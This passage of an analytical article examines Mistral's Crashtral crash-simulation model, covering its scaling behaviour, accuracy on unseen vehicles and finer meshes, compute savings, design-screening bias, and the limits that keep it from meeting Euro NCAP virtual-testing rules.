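These figures don't include the simulation's own error. For the public Yaris model, that was about 15% in peak wall force, compared with Armadillo's errors of 0.70% for OLC and 5.65% for peak deceleration. The quantities and vehicles differ, but if the pickup simulations are anywhere near as inaccurate, reducing Armadillo's error from 7 mm to 5 mm would help a carmaker less than training it on a better vehicle model.

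## Larger models, new vehicles and finer meshes

A network trained on one pickup is useful for variants of that pickup. Carmakers also need predictions for vehicles that nobody has simulated yet, on finer meshes than the public ones. Mistral tested whether a single pretrained model can serve many vehicles and mesh sizes, and whether this ability improves as networks and training sets grow. Both hypotheses are borrowed from language models. Mistral concludes that its results support both, and they mostly do. But Crashtral still has to train on some crashes of a new vehicle before its predictions for that vehicle are accurate.

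### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, for how a network's error falls as the network or its training set grows. A common form is

$$E(N) = E_\infty + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters or training examples, $A$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants, and $E_\infty$ is the error that remains however large $N$ becomes. If $E_\infty$ is close to zero, every doubling of $N$ cuts the error by the same percentage. Such a curve is valuable because developers can fit it to small, cheap networks and estimate how good a large one will be before they pay for it.

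Armadillo's errors on Pickup 1 are enough for a rough estimate of $\alpha$. Between the S and M sizes, with $E_\infty$ set to zero, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{\ln(7.80/7.33)}{\ln(358/29)} \approx 0.025$$

and between M and L it is 0.021. The two values nearly agree, as they should if the formula holds, but both are tiny. Doubling the network reduces the error by about 1.6%. A curve with $\alpha$ = 0.1 that levels off at 5.7 mm fits the three points equally well, so they can't settle where the improvement would end. For the next step up it hardly matters. Both curves put a network with 15 billion parameters at 6.7 to 6.8 mm, a gain of about a third of a millimetre for ten times the parameters.

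A larger network helps little on a single vehicle, probably because variants of one pickup are so alike that 29 million parameters can capture most of the differences. Mistral's claim about scale mainly concerns training on all eight vehicles together, where there is much more to learn.

### One generalist against eight specialists

Mistral compared one model trained on all eight vehicles with eight specialists, each trained on one. *Mistral brings transformer scaling to crash physics* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the generalist with 1.5 billion parameters outperformed the specialists on the same compute budget. Presumably the eight specialists shared that budget, so training the generalist used about as much computation per vehicle as training each specialist. If so, the generalist's advantage on each vehicle has to come from training on the other seven, not from longer training.

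The specialists also had plenty of data, about 5,000 simulations each on average. If sedan and SUV crashes still improve predictions for a pickup that already has thousands of its own simulations, the network must be learning something the vehicles have in common, such as how a rail of a given thickness folds. This is good evidence for the first hypothesis, at least for vehicles in the training set.

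The generalist's advantage over the specialists depends on scale, as Razzaq notes. Mistral singles out the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, as the one that "learns crash physics across vehicles and is the most accurate", so a generalist with 29 million presumably does no better than the specialists.

This pattern makes sense because a generalist trains on more data but must share its parameters among eight vehicles. Suppose, as an invented example, that training on the other vehicles' crashes reduces the error by 0.5 mm at any network size, while sharing the parameters adds 1 mm in a small network and 0.2 mm in a large one. The small generalist's error would then be 0.5 mm higher than the specialists', and the large one's would be 0.3 mm lower.

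For carmakers, this means that the version with the demonstrated advantage is also the most demanding to run.

A study of a related problem also favours generalists. *Neural network scaling and generalization for 3D strain fields in heterogeneous materials* (2026) compares four specialists, each trained on one type of internal material structure, with a generalist trained on all four. Every network was trained until its mean error reached 1%. The quickest specialist needed 3,264 training steps and the generalist 9,984. Four specialists would therefore need at least 13,056 steps in total, so the generalist reached the same accuracy on all four materials with at least 23% fewer. The specialists were also less accurate on materials they hadn't trained on, though how much less varied widely with the materials involved. The generalist had trained on all four materials, so its results don't show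 how well it would handle a fifth.

### A vehicle outside the training set

Crashtral's zero-shot displacement error is 106.2 mm on a pickup that was not in the pretraining set, about 15 times the 7.11 mm that Armadillo reached on a pickup it had trained on. In CarCrashNet's Silverado crashes, the nodes typically move about 360 mm, so an error of this size is around 30% of the motion. The prediction has some value, but it is too inaccurate for an engineer to use in assessing footwell deformation.

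Misjudging the stiffness of the front end could alone account for a large part of the error. If the network predicts that the truck travels 10 cm too far before stopping, every node behind the crumple zone ends up 10 cm too far forward, even if the folds are in the right places. The safety measures would still be badly wrong. In the earlier example of a car that crushes by 60 cm, the passenger has about 50 cm to stop in and the OLC is 25 g. An extra 10 cm of crush would lower the OLC to 21 g, and 10 cm less would raise it to 31 g.

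An error shared by all variants of a vehicle matters less when an engineer only needs to know which variant is better. Something similar seems to happen in aerodynamics. *Scaling Physics AI for Automotive Aerodynamics, Part II*, from PhysicsX, which sells the model it tests, reports that the model loses accuracy on new car designs by every measure, but that its predictions of the direction of small changes in the forces hold up best. The same may not be true of crashes, where small differences matter more than in airflow. Whether Crashtral can rank variants of an unfamiliar vehicle would need a separate test, because the 106.2 mm figure is consistent with either answer.

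Fine-tuning on 100 simulations of the new pickup cuts the error by 84%, to 16.9 mm. That is still 2.4 times the error on Pickup 1, but Armadillo probably had about 4,600 training simulations for that vehicle, 46 times as many. The drop alone doesn't prove that pretraining helped, because a network without pretraining also learns a good deal from 100 simulations. The useful comparison is with such a network.

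Mistral made such a comparison. Schock reports that Crashtral needed 44 new simulations to reach a target accuracy on a previously unseen truck, while the best single-vehicle model needed 108. The truck is probably the pickup. Although Schock uses the German word for a lorry, Americans call pickups trucks, and Mistral kept only two vehicles out of pretraining.

Neither Schock nor Faisal, who gives the same two numbers, says what the target was. If it was a displacement error on this pickup, it must be above 16.9 mm, because Crashtral reached it with 44 simulations and was at 16.9 mm with 100. How far above depends on how quickly the error falls. With exponents between 0.3 and 0.5, which are guesses, the error at 44 simulations would be

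$$16.9 \times \left(\frac{100}{44}\right)^{0.3\ \text{to}\ 0.5} \approx 22\ \text{to}\ 25\ \text{mm}$$

The target error was probably a little over two centimetres, about three times the error on Pickup 1. Reaching an error of 7 mm on a new vehicle would take many more than 44 simulations.

The meaning of 108 also depends on how the baseline model was trained. Mistral says in its summary that Crashtral adapts with far fewer simulations than a model trained from scratch, which suggests that the baseline had no earlier training on crashes. But "the best single-vehicle model" could also be one that was trained on one other vehicle and then fine-tuned on the truck. Outperforming that stronger baseline would show that training on eight vehicles prepares a model better than training on one, and Crashtral's advantage over a model trained from scratch would probably be larger than 108 to 44.

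### Does pretraining always help?

A ratio measured at one target accuracy may not hold at others. *SimpFlow* (2026) describes a network pretrained on simplified fluid flow and then fine-tuned on other tasks, including predicting the highest von Mises stress each point reaches during a car crash. The table gives the relative errors on test crashes.

| Training crashes | From scratch | Pretrained on flow | Change in error |
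|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.551 | 0.479 | −13.2% |
| 40 | 0.315 | 0.384 | +21.7% |
| 60 | 0.172 | 0.185 | +7.7% |
| 80 | 0.124 | 0.123 | −0.7% |

Pretraining helped with a budget of 20 crashes, but it hurt with 40 and 60 and made almost no difference with 80. Each figure comes from a single random seed, so some of these differences may be noise.

Crashtral's pretraining is much closer to its final task, so I don't expect it to do harm in this way. The result is consistent with Johannes Brandstetter's warning to Dotson that one model may be hard to use across many fields of engineering. A model that works for vehicle collisions may not suit aerospace or semiconductor design.

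### Meshes ten times finer

Mistral also tested Crashtral on more detailed meshes, closer to those carmakers use. Faisal reports that after fine-tuning on meshes ten times finer than those in pretraining, Crashtral reached a relative error of about 3% with 18 times fewer simulations than training from scratch required. O'Shei adds that the result holds for both displacement and plastic strain. If the percentage is relative to how far the nodes move, the error on the Silverado's 360 mm would be about 11 mm.

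"Ten times finer" most likely means ten times as many elements. That gives 7 to 27 million nodes, which matches Mistral's figure for production vehicles, and makes the edges about 3.2 times shorter, for example 2.5 mm instead of 8 mm. If the edges were ten times shorter, there would be a hundred times as many elements, and even the smallest pretraining mesh would grow to 70 million nodes, more than the 60 million that Mistral reports for four H200s.

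A patch still has at most 128 elements, so with the finer mesh it shrinks from about 9 cm square to less than 3 cm, and the vehicle has roughly ten times as many patches. Each token then represents a smaller piece of metal than almost any in pretraining. The correct answer also changes slightly, as it did in the OpenRadioss runs of the Yaris, because a finer mesh can form tighter folds.

Most of the crash stays the same, however, which may be why the saving is so much larger than the factor of 2.5 for the new truck. If the fine mesh was a refined version of one of the eight pretraining vehicles, Crashtral had already trained on thousands of coarse crashes of that vehicle, while the model it was compared with had trained on none. Coarse simulations, which need less computing, would then have replaced fine ones, which is useful to a carmaker but different from learning a new vehicle.

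A better baseline would be a specialist pretrained on coarse crashes of the same vehicle, then fine-tuned on the fine mesh. It might need only slightly more simulations than Crashtral, which would mean that training on the other seven vehicles contributed little to the factor of 18.

### What the saving is worth

On the truck, Crashtral saved 108 − 44 = 64 simulations. At 218 core-hours each, the average for Mistral's dataset, that is about 14,000 core-hours. The 39,824 pretraining simulations took about 8.7 million core-hours at the same rate, so Mistral would have to adapt the model to 622 new vehicles to save as much computation as those simulations used. This figure does not include the computation for training the network.

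The balance improves quickly with finer meshes. With ten times as many elements, each step takes ten times as much computation, and edges 3.2 times shorter require 3.2 times as many steps, so each simulation takes about 32 times as much computation. Generating the pretraining data takes the same amount as before, because Mistral used coarse meshes for it. In the table, Crashtral is assumed to save 64 simulations per vehicle on every mesh.

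| Mesh | Core-hours per simulation | Core-hours saved per vehicle | New vehicles needed to cover the pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in pretraining | 218 | 14,000 | 622 |
| Ten times finer | 6,900 | 440,000 | 20 |
| Most detailed production models (24 hours on 1,000 cores) | 24,000 | 1,500,000 | 6 |

The saving on a fine mesh could be even larger if the factor of 18 applies. If Crashtral needs 20 fine simulations, a network trained from scratch would need 360. For a single vehicle, the 340 simulations saved would take 2.3 million core-hours, more than a quarter of what it took to produce the pretraining data.

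Mistral pays for pretraining once, and the saving recurs each time someone adapts the model to a new vehicle. Six or even twenty new vehicles is a small number for the whole car industry. A carmaker that downloads the weights Mistral plans to publish doesn't have to recover the pretraining cost, so any saving is a gain.

The gain may still be modest. At 2,000 or more virtual crashes a week, BMW Group would finish 64 in less than six hours. A carmaker of that size could easily run 108 simulations of a new vehicle. The difference matters more to a company with less computing power, or early in a programme, when engineers change the basic design so often that they would have to fine-tune the model repeatedly.

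### How much two held-out vehicles can prove

Hundreds of test crashes give Mistral a precise error for one pickup, but not for other vehicles. If the error varies between vehicles with a standard deviation $\sigma_v$, and between crashes of the same vehicle with $\sigma_c$, then a test with $m$ crashes of each of $V$ vehicles estimates the average error for new vehicles with an uncertainty of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_v^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{Vm}}$$

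Adding crashes reduces only the second term. With one vehicle, 873 crashes, $\sigma_v$ = 5 mm and $\sigma_c$ = 7 mm, the uncertainty is 5.0 mm, and it would still be 5.0 mm with a million crashes.

Even if fine-tuning worked well on both held-out vehicles, two successes are weak evidence that it would work on others. If it worked on only 22% of all vehicles, it would still work on both of two randomly chosen ones about 5% of the time. By the same 5% standard, ten successes out of ten would rule out any success rate below 74%.

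Mistral could run ten such tests with its existing simulations by pretraining the model ten times, leaving out a different vehicle each time, and fine-tuning each version on the vehicle it left out. This would take a lot of GPU time at 1.5 billion parameters, but testing the smaller sizes would take less and would still show how much the results vary.

*Large Geometry Models Are Priors For Fast Physics Pretraining* (2026), an aerodynamics paper, reports more thorough testing. It compares a network pretrained on 14,304 meshes with the same network trained from scratch, both predicting air pressure on cars. Pretraining lowered the error by 18–38% at every amount of fine-tuning data. The fine-tuning was repeated with three random seeds, and in every case the improvement was larger than the uncertainty calculated across both seeds and cars.

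More vehicles would improve the model as well as the tests. If the zero-shot error fell in inverse proportion to the number of pretraining vehicles, Crashtral would need about 50 of them to reach 16.9 mm on a new pickup without fine-tuning. If the error fell only with the inverse square root of that number, Crashtral would need more than 300. Both rates are assumptions, but either way there are far too few public vehicle models, and only carmakers' archives are likely to contain enough. Aerodynamics researchers can find varied data more easily. A group at the Technical University of Munich pretrained its AeroTransformer on about 30,000 samples with diverse shapes, and still fine-tunes it with a few hundred samples for each task.

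How hard it is to adapt Crashtral also depends on the vehicle. The zero-shot error was over 10 cm even though the pretraining set probably included another pickup. An electric car would probably be harder and might need more than 44 simulations. A carmaker's next car could be easier, since new cars often share a platform with older ones, and a version of Crashtral already fine-tuned on those would have less to learn.

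## How carmakers could use it, and what it does not cover

Most carmakers can't try Crashtral on their own vehicles yet. Mistral launched it as an early preview for partners and customers, and plans to release the weights in January 2027 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. After that, Mistral will offer help with fine-tuning through a service called Forge. Mistral has not named a price, according to Schock.

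Until then, outsiders can use the public demonstration. Besides the viewer that shows predictions next to reference simulations, it has a mode in which users adjust a vehicle's design and see a prediction for that variant. This is closer to an engineer's work, but users can judge the model's speed but not its accuracy, because they have no reference simulation to compare the prediction with. Running one would take a couple of hours on 100 processor cores.

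Three companies are testing or considering the model, according to press accounts. Stellantis, the maker of Jeep, is comparing it with its own crash data. This is the most informative of the three efforts, because Stellantis can test the model on vehicles and meshes that Mistral did not choose. Tata Motors is exploring a collaboration, Faisal reports, which could mean anything from early talks to a trial. Tata Consultancy Services, an IT and engineering firm from the same group, is evaluating Crashtral for industrial workflows, and Schock mentions feasibility studies in crash engineering. Neither Faisal nor Schock lists BMW, Mistral's partner in crash simulation, among the testers. At launch, Schock knew of no independent measurements of the model's accuracy.

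### Why open weights matter to carmakers

To get a prediction from a model on another company's server, a carmaker would have to upload its mesh, possibly years before the car goes on sale. The file contains the shape and thickness of every panel, the grades of steel and the position of each weld. Fine-tuning would also require uploading dozens of complete simulations, which show where the structure is weak.

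Carmakers guard such files closely, as SEAT does with the vehicle model that Curtosi and colleagues used. Neil Ashton, Mistral's vice president of computational engineering, told Dotson the sector is "deeply sensitive about its IP and its data".

Crashtral's weights are open and its largest version takes up about 3 gigabytes, so a carmaker can run it on its own hardware without sending a design to anyone. A carmaker that fine-tunes the model would have to protect the new weights as carefully as its simulations, because those weights contain information about the vehicles they were trained on.

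A carmaker that downloads a model can also keep the same version throughout a vehicle programme. If a provider updates a hosted model partway through, the predicted ranking of two designs may change even though the designs have not.

Besides the weights, a carmaker needs the software that cuts a mesh into patches, code for fine-tuning, and a licence that allows commercial use. Companies without a machine learning team will probably prefer Forge. Mistral promises that they will keep control of their data there too.

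### From a thousand variants to a prototype

Mistral wants engineers to screen many variants with Crashtral, run full simulations of the most promising ones, and then crash prototypes of the few that remain. Engineers already do the last two steps. The first lets them consider designs they would otherwise not have the computing time to simulate.

Suppose a team wants to explore 1,000 variants of a car with a mesh of 20 million nodes. Each full simulation takes 24 hours on 1,000 cores, the upper end of Mistral's range, and the team has 10,000 cores and one H200. It fine-tunes Crashtral on 100 simulations, predicts 24 frames for every variant and simulates the best 20 in full. (Whether 100 simulations are enough on such a fine mesh is an assumption.)

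| Step | Computation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate 100 variants for fine-tuning | 2.4 million core-hours | 10 days |
| Predict all 1,000 variants | 60 GPU-hours | 2.5 days |
| Simulate the best 20 in full | 480,000 core-hours | 2 days |
| For comparison: simulate all 1,000 | 24 million core-hours | 100 days |

Including a day or two for fine-tuning, the new workflow takes about 16 days instead of 100. That is roughly six times faster, although a single prediction is 400 times faster than a single simulation. Most of the 16 days go into producing the fine-tuning data. A second round of 1,000 variants of the same car needs no new data, so it would take 4.5 days. If the team already had 100 suitable simulations from its ordinary work, the first round would take about 6 days.

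This estimate suits changes such as sheet thickness, where the team can reuse its mesh. A thousand different shapes need a thousand meshes, and preparing them could take longer than all the other steps combined.

### Why the best prediction is usually too good

The variant with the best predicted result is likely to be one that the model's error made look better than it is. This happens in any selection from noisy measurements, and the effect grows with the number of candidates.

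Suppose all 1,000 variants have the same OLC of 25 g, and the model's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.70 g. That standard deviation matches the average error of 0.56 g that Razzaq gives for 128 held-out crashes.

Among 1,000 random draws from a bell curve, the most extreme in one direction lies on average 3.24 standard deviations from the middle. The apparent winner therefore looks better than it is by

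$$3.24 \times 0.70\ g \approx 2.3\ g$$

The variant with the best prediction has a predicted OLC of about 22.7 g, but it is no safer than the other 999. The false improvement would be 1.1 g with 10 variants and 2.7 g with 10,000. More predictions make the problem worse, and engineers can easily run more because each takes only a few minutes.

Real variants do differ, so the ranking is useful. Suppose their true OLC values also follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 g. The variant with the lowest predicted OLC would appear 4.0 g better than average but would actually be 2.7 g better, so the model would overstate its improvement by 1.3 g. The best of the 1,000 variants would be about 3.2 g better than average, so the variant selected with the model would still provide most of the available improvement.

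Simulating the finalists in full corrects the overstatement and leads to a better choice, because engineers then judge each design by its simulated OLC. In this example, the top 20 predictions include the best variant about four times in five, and the lowest OLC among those 20 is on average within about 0.1 g of the best variant's.

The model's errors on similar variants are probably correlated. If half the variance of the error is common to all the variants, that half doesn't affect the ranking, and the 2.3 g in the first example falls to 1.6 g. But an automatic search for the best design tends to end up with designs unlike those in the training data, and the model is likely to make larger errors on such designs.

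Engineers can reduce the problem by adding the 20 new simulations to the fine-tuning data, since these cover the designs whose performance the model overestimated. They could also simulate a few of the rejected variants, chosen at random, because they would otherwise never notice a good design that the model had wrongly ranked near the bottom.

The solver has errors too, so the best of the 20 simulated finalists will also tend to look slightly better than it is, which only a physical test can correct.

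### Could development take two years instead of three?

Johannes Brandstetter told Dotson that car development could fall from three years to two, but his own estimate doesn't quite support that. He estimates that crash simulation takes about 30% of the time, or 10.8 months out of 36, so eliminating it entirely would still leave 25.2 months. Carmakers can't eliminate it, because Mistral's workflow still needs simulations for fine-tuning and for the finalist designs.

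The time carmakers could save depends on how much of the 10.8 months Crashtral can speed up. Some of that time presumably goes into preparing meshes, interpreting results and deciding what to change, which Crashtral does not make faster. The 30% also appears to cover every type of crash that carmakers simulate, but Crashtral predicts only frontal impacts against a wall. The table uses the sixfold speedup from the example above.

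| Share of crash simulation time that Crashtral can speed up | Months saved at six times the speed | Months saved if that part took no time |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 9.0 | 10.8 |
| Half | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| A quarter | 2.3 | 2.7 |

The last row is probably closest to what the current version could do. Even then, a carmaker would get that saving only if crash work were holding up the programme. If the factory needs the same months to prepare its tools, for example, finishing the simulations early doesn't bring production forward.

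The rest of a year's saving would most plausibly come from avoiding late redesigns. When a prototype fails a crash test, engineers may have to change the structure, order new tools, build another prototype and repeat the test. Dotson writes that designs explored more thoroughly would not have to be redone. If early screening prevented one such redesign, it could save months that Brandstetter's 30% doesn't include. Similar models for other slow calculations, such as aerodynamics, could shorten the programme further.

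Carmakers may also use the saved time to test more designs. A team that can screen six times as many variants in the same number of months may end up with a lighter or safer car but the same launch date. In its announcement, Mistral is more cautious than Brandstetter and promises only that an adapted Crashtral will help carmakers shorten the time to market.

### What the model leaves out

Faisal reports that Crashtral covers only frontal impacts and that Mistral plans to add side and rear collisions in later versions. The pretraining covers only one type of frontal impact, in which the car hits a rigid wall across its full width at 56.3 km/h. Hitting a tree, or half the width of another car, loads the structure very differently.

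The model also has no inputs or outputs that describe a crash-test dummy, a seat belt or an airbag. OLC doesn't make up for this because it assumes an ideal restraint, so two cars with the same structure get the same OLC even if one has a badly timed airbag.

Engineers can get around this by calculating the cabin's deceleration from Crashtral's predictions and applying it to a separate simulation of the seat, restraints and dummy. But peak deceleration is the safety measure that Armadillo predicts least accurately.

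Crashtral doesn't output whether a sheet has torn or a weld has failed. If Mistral allowed welds to fail in the training simulations, the network could have learned how the structure moves afterwards, and an engineer might notice that two joined panels have moved apart. A tear within a panel would be harder to predict because Armadillo describes each patch of metal as a smooth surface, so only the small corrections to individual nodes could represent a crack across the middle of a patch.

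For an electric car, the model could at best predict how far the structure pushes into the battery case. It has no electrical or thermal outputs, so it can't predict a short circuit or a fire. Engineers would have to judge those risks from the deformation or with another model.

Mistral describes Crashtral as the first of a family of models, which fits Brandstetter's caution that one model may not serve many fields of engineering. Dotson suggests that the methods for representing shapes, training networks and checking their outputs are more likely than the crash model itself to carry over to other fields.

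### What safety ratings and approval require

Carmakers need good results in several official tests, and Crashtral's pretraining matches only one of them closely.

| Test | Obstacle | How it differs from Crashtral's training crashes |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA frontal rating | Rigid wall, full width | No difference in obstacle or speed |
| UN Regulation 137 (approval) | Rigid wall, full width | Lower speed, 50 km/h |
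| Euro NCAP full width (rating) | Wall with a deformable face | Softer obstacle |
| Euro NCAP offset (rating) | Moving trolley with a deformable barrier | Different obstacle, partial overlap |
| Euro NCAP side (rating) | Moving barrier or pole | Different direction |

Carmakers need approval to sell a car, which is separate from the rating that shows buyers how well it protects people. The United Nations (2015) lists 51 parties to Regulation 137, which governs the approval of passenger cars for frontal collisions. Seidl, Edwards and colleagues describe its test as a 50 km/h impact with a dummy representing an average-sized man in the driver's seat and one representing a small woman beside it. At that speed, the car has 21% less kinetic energy than in Crashtral's training crashes.

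The regulation focuses on the restraints, so the result depends on measurements from the dummies. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it originally limited chest compression to 42 mm, with a limit of 34 mm from 2020 for the dummy representing a small woman. A carmaker can't calculate chest compression from the shape of the car alone.

Approval for side collisions also depends on a prescribed impact test. The regulation on EUR-Lex applies to a vehicle type, defined partly by the structure and materials of the side walls if changes to them would worsen the test result. A late change that weakens the sides can therefore make the car a different type for approval purposes.

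In Euro NCAP's 2026 scheme, a car can earn up to 100 points for crash protection. *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* gives 40 of them to frontal impact, 35 to side impact and 5 to rear impact. Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Frontal Impact Protocol* (2026) divides the 40 frontal points into 20 for the offset test, 10 for the full-width test and 10 for sled and virtual tests. The full-width test is the closest to Crashtral's training crashes, but its wall has a block of honeycomb on it that absorbs energy as it crushes. The laboratory also records the voltage of the car's high-voltage battery in these crashes. Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Side Impact* (2026) gives 15 of the 35 side-impact points to a moving-barrier test and 10 to a pole test.

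Carmakers earn 10 of Euro NCAP's 40 points for frontal impact partly with simulations. These cover speeds of 35, 50 and 56 km/h with dummies of a small woman, an average man and a large man. Testing every combination physically would take many more sled runs. Schock's statement that Euro NCAP's tests remain physical crashes is true of the other 30 points.

Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Virtual Testing Protocol* (2025) sets out how a carmaker has to earn trust in its simulations:

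1. The carmaker shows that its simulated dummies behave like the physical ones.
2. It simulates all the prescribed cases and submits the results at least two weeks before the physical sled tests.
3. A laboratory runs two of the cases on a sled, which reproduces the deceleration of a crash without wrecking a whole car.
4. Euro NCAP compares the two sets of results. If they agree well enough, the simulations count towards the rating.

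Because the carmaker submits its predictions first, it can't adjust the model to fit the measurements. If the results disagree, it may repeat the two simulations, changing only a few conditions to match the sled test, such as the dummy's position or the deceleration curve.

The required agreement is fairly loose. For key sensors, the simulated and measured curves must score above 0.5 for similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. For each injury measure that reaches at least half its limit in the physical test, the simulated value must also differ from the measured one by no more than 30% of that limit. Suppose the limit for chest compression is 40 mm and the sled test gives 30 mm. Any simulated value between 18 and 42 mm would pass, including some above the limit.

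Crashtral would still not qualify, mainly because of requirements other than accuracy. The simulation must include the seat, belts and airbags, and the carmaker must keep its material data, including fracture settings, the same throughout. Two of the quality checks apply only to a solver. Mass scaling may add no more than 5% to the model's mass, and hourglass energy, which comes from false zigzag deformations of simple elements, must stay below 10% of the internal energy. A neural network has no time step that requires mass scaling, and it doesn't calculate hourglass energy. Euro NCAP would have to write different checks before it could accept a neural network's predictions.

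Mistral's results, at five-millisecond intervals, are also too coarse for Euro NCAP, which requires signals sampled at least 10,000 times a second, or every 0.1 milliseconds. At Euro NCAP's rate, a 120-millisecond crash would need 1,200 frames, which would take three hours on one H200 for a mesh of 20 million nodes. Crashtral could run that many frames, but its published results don't show how accurate the motion would be between frames five milliseconds apart.
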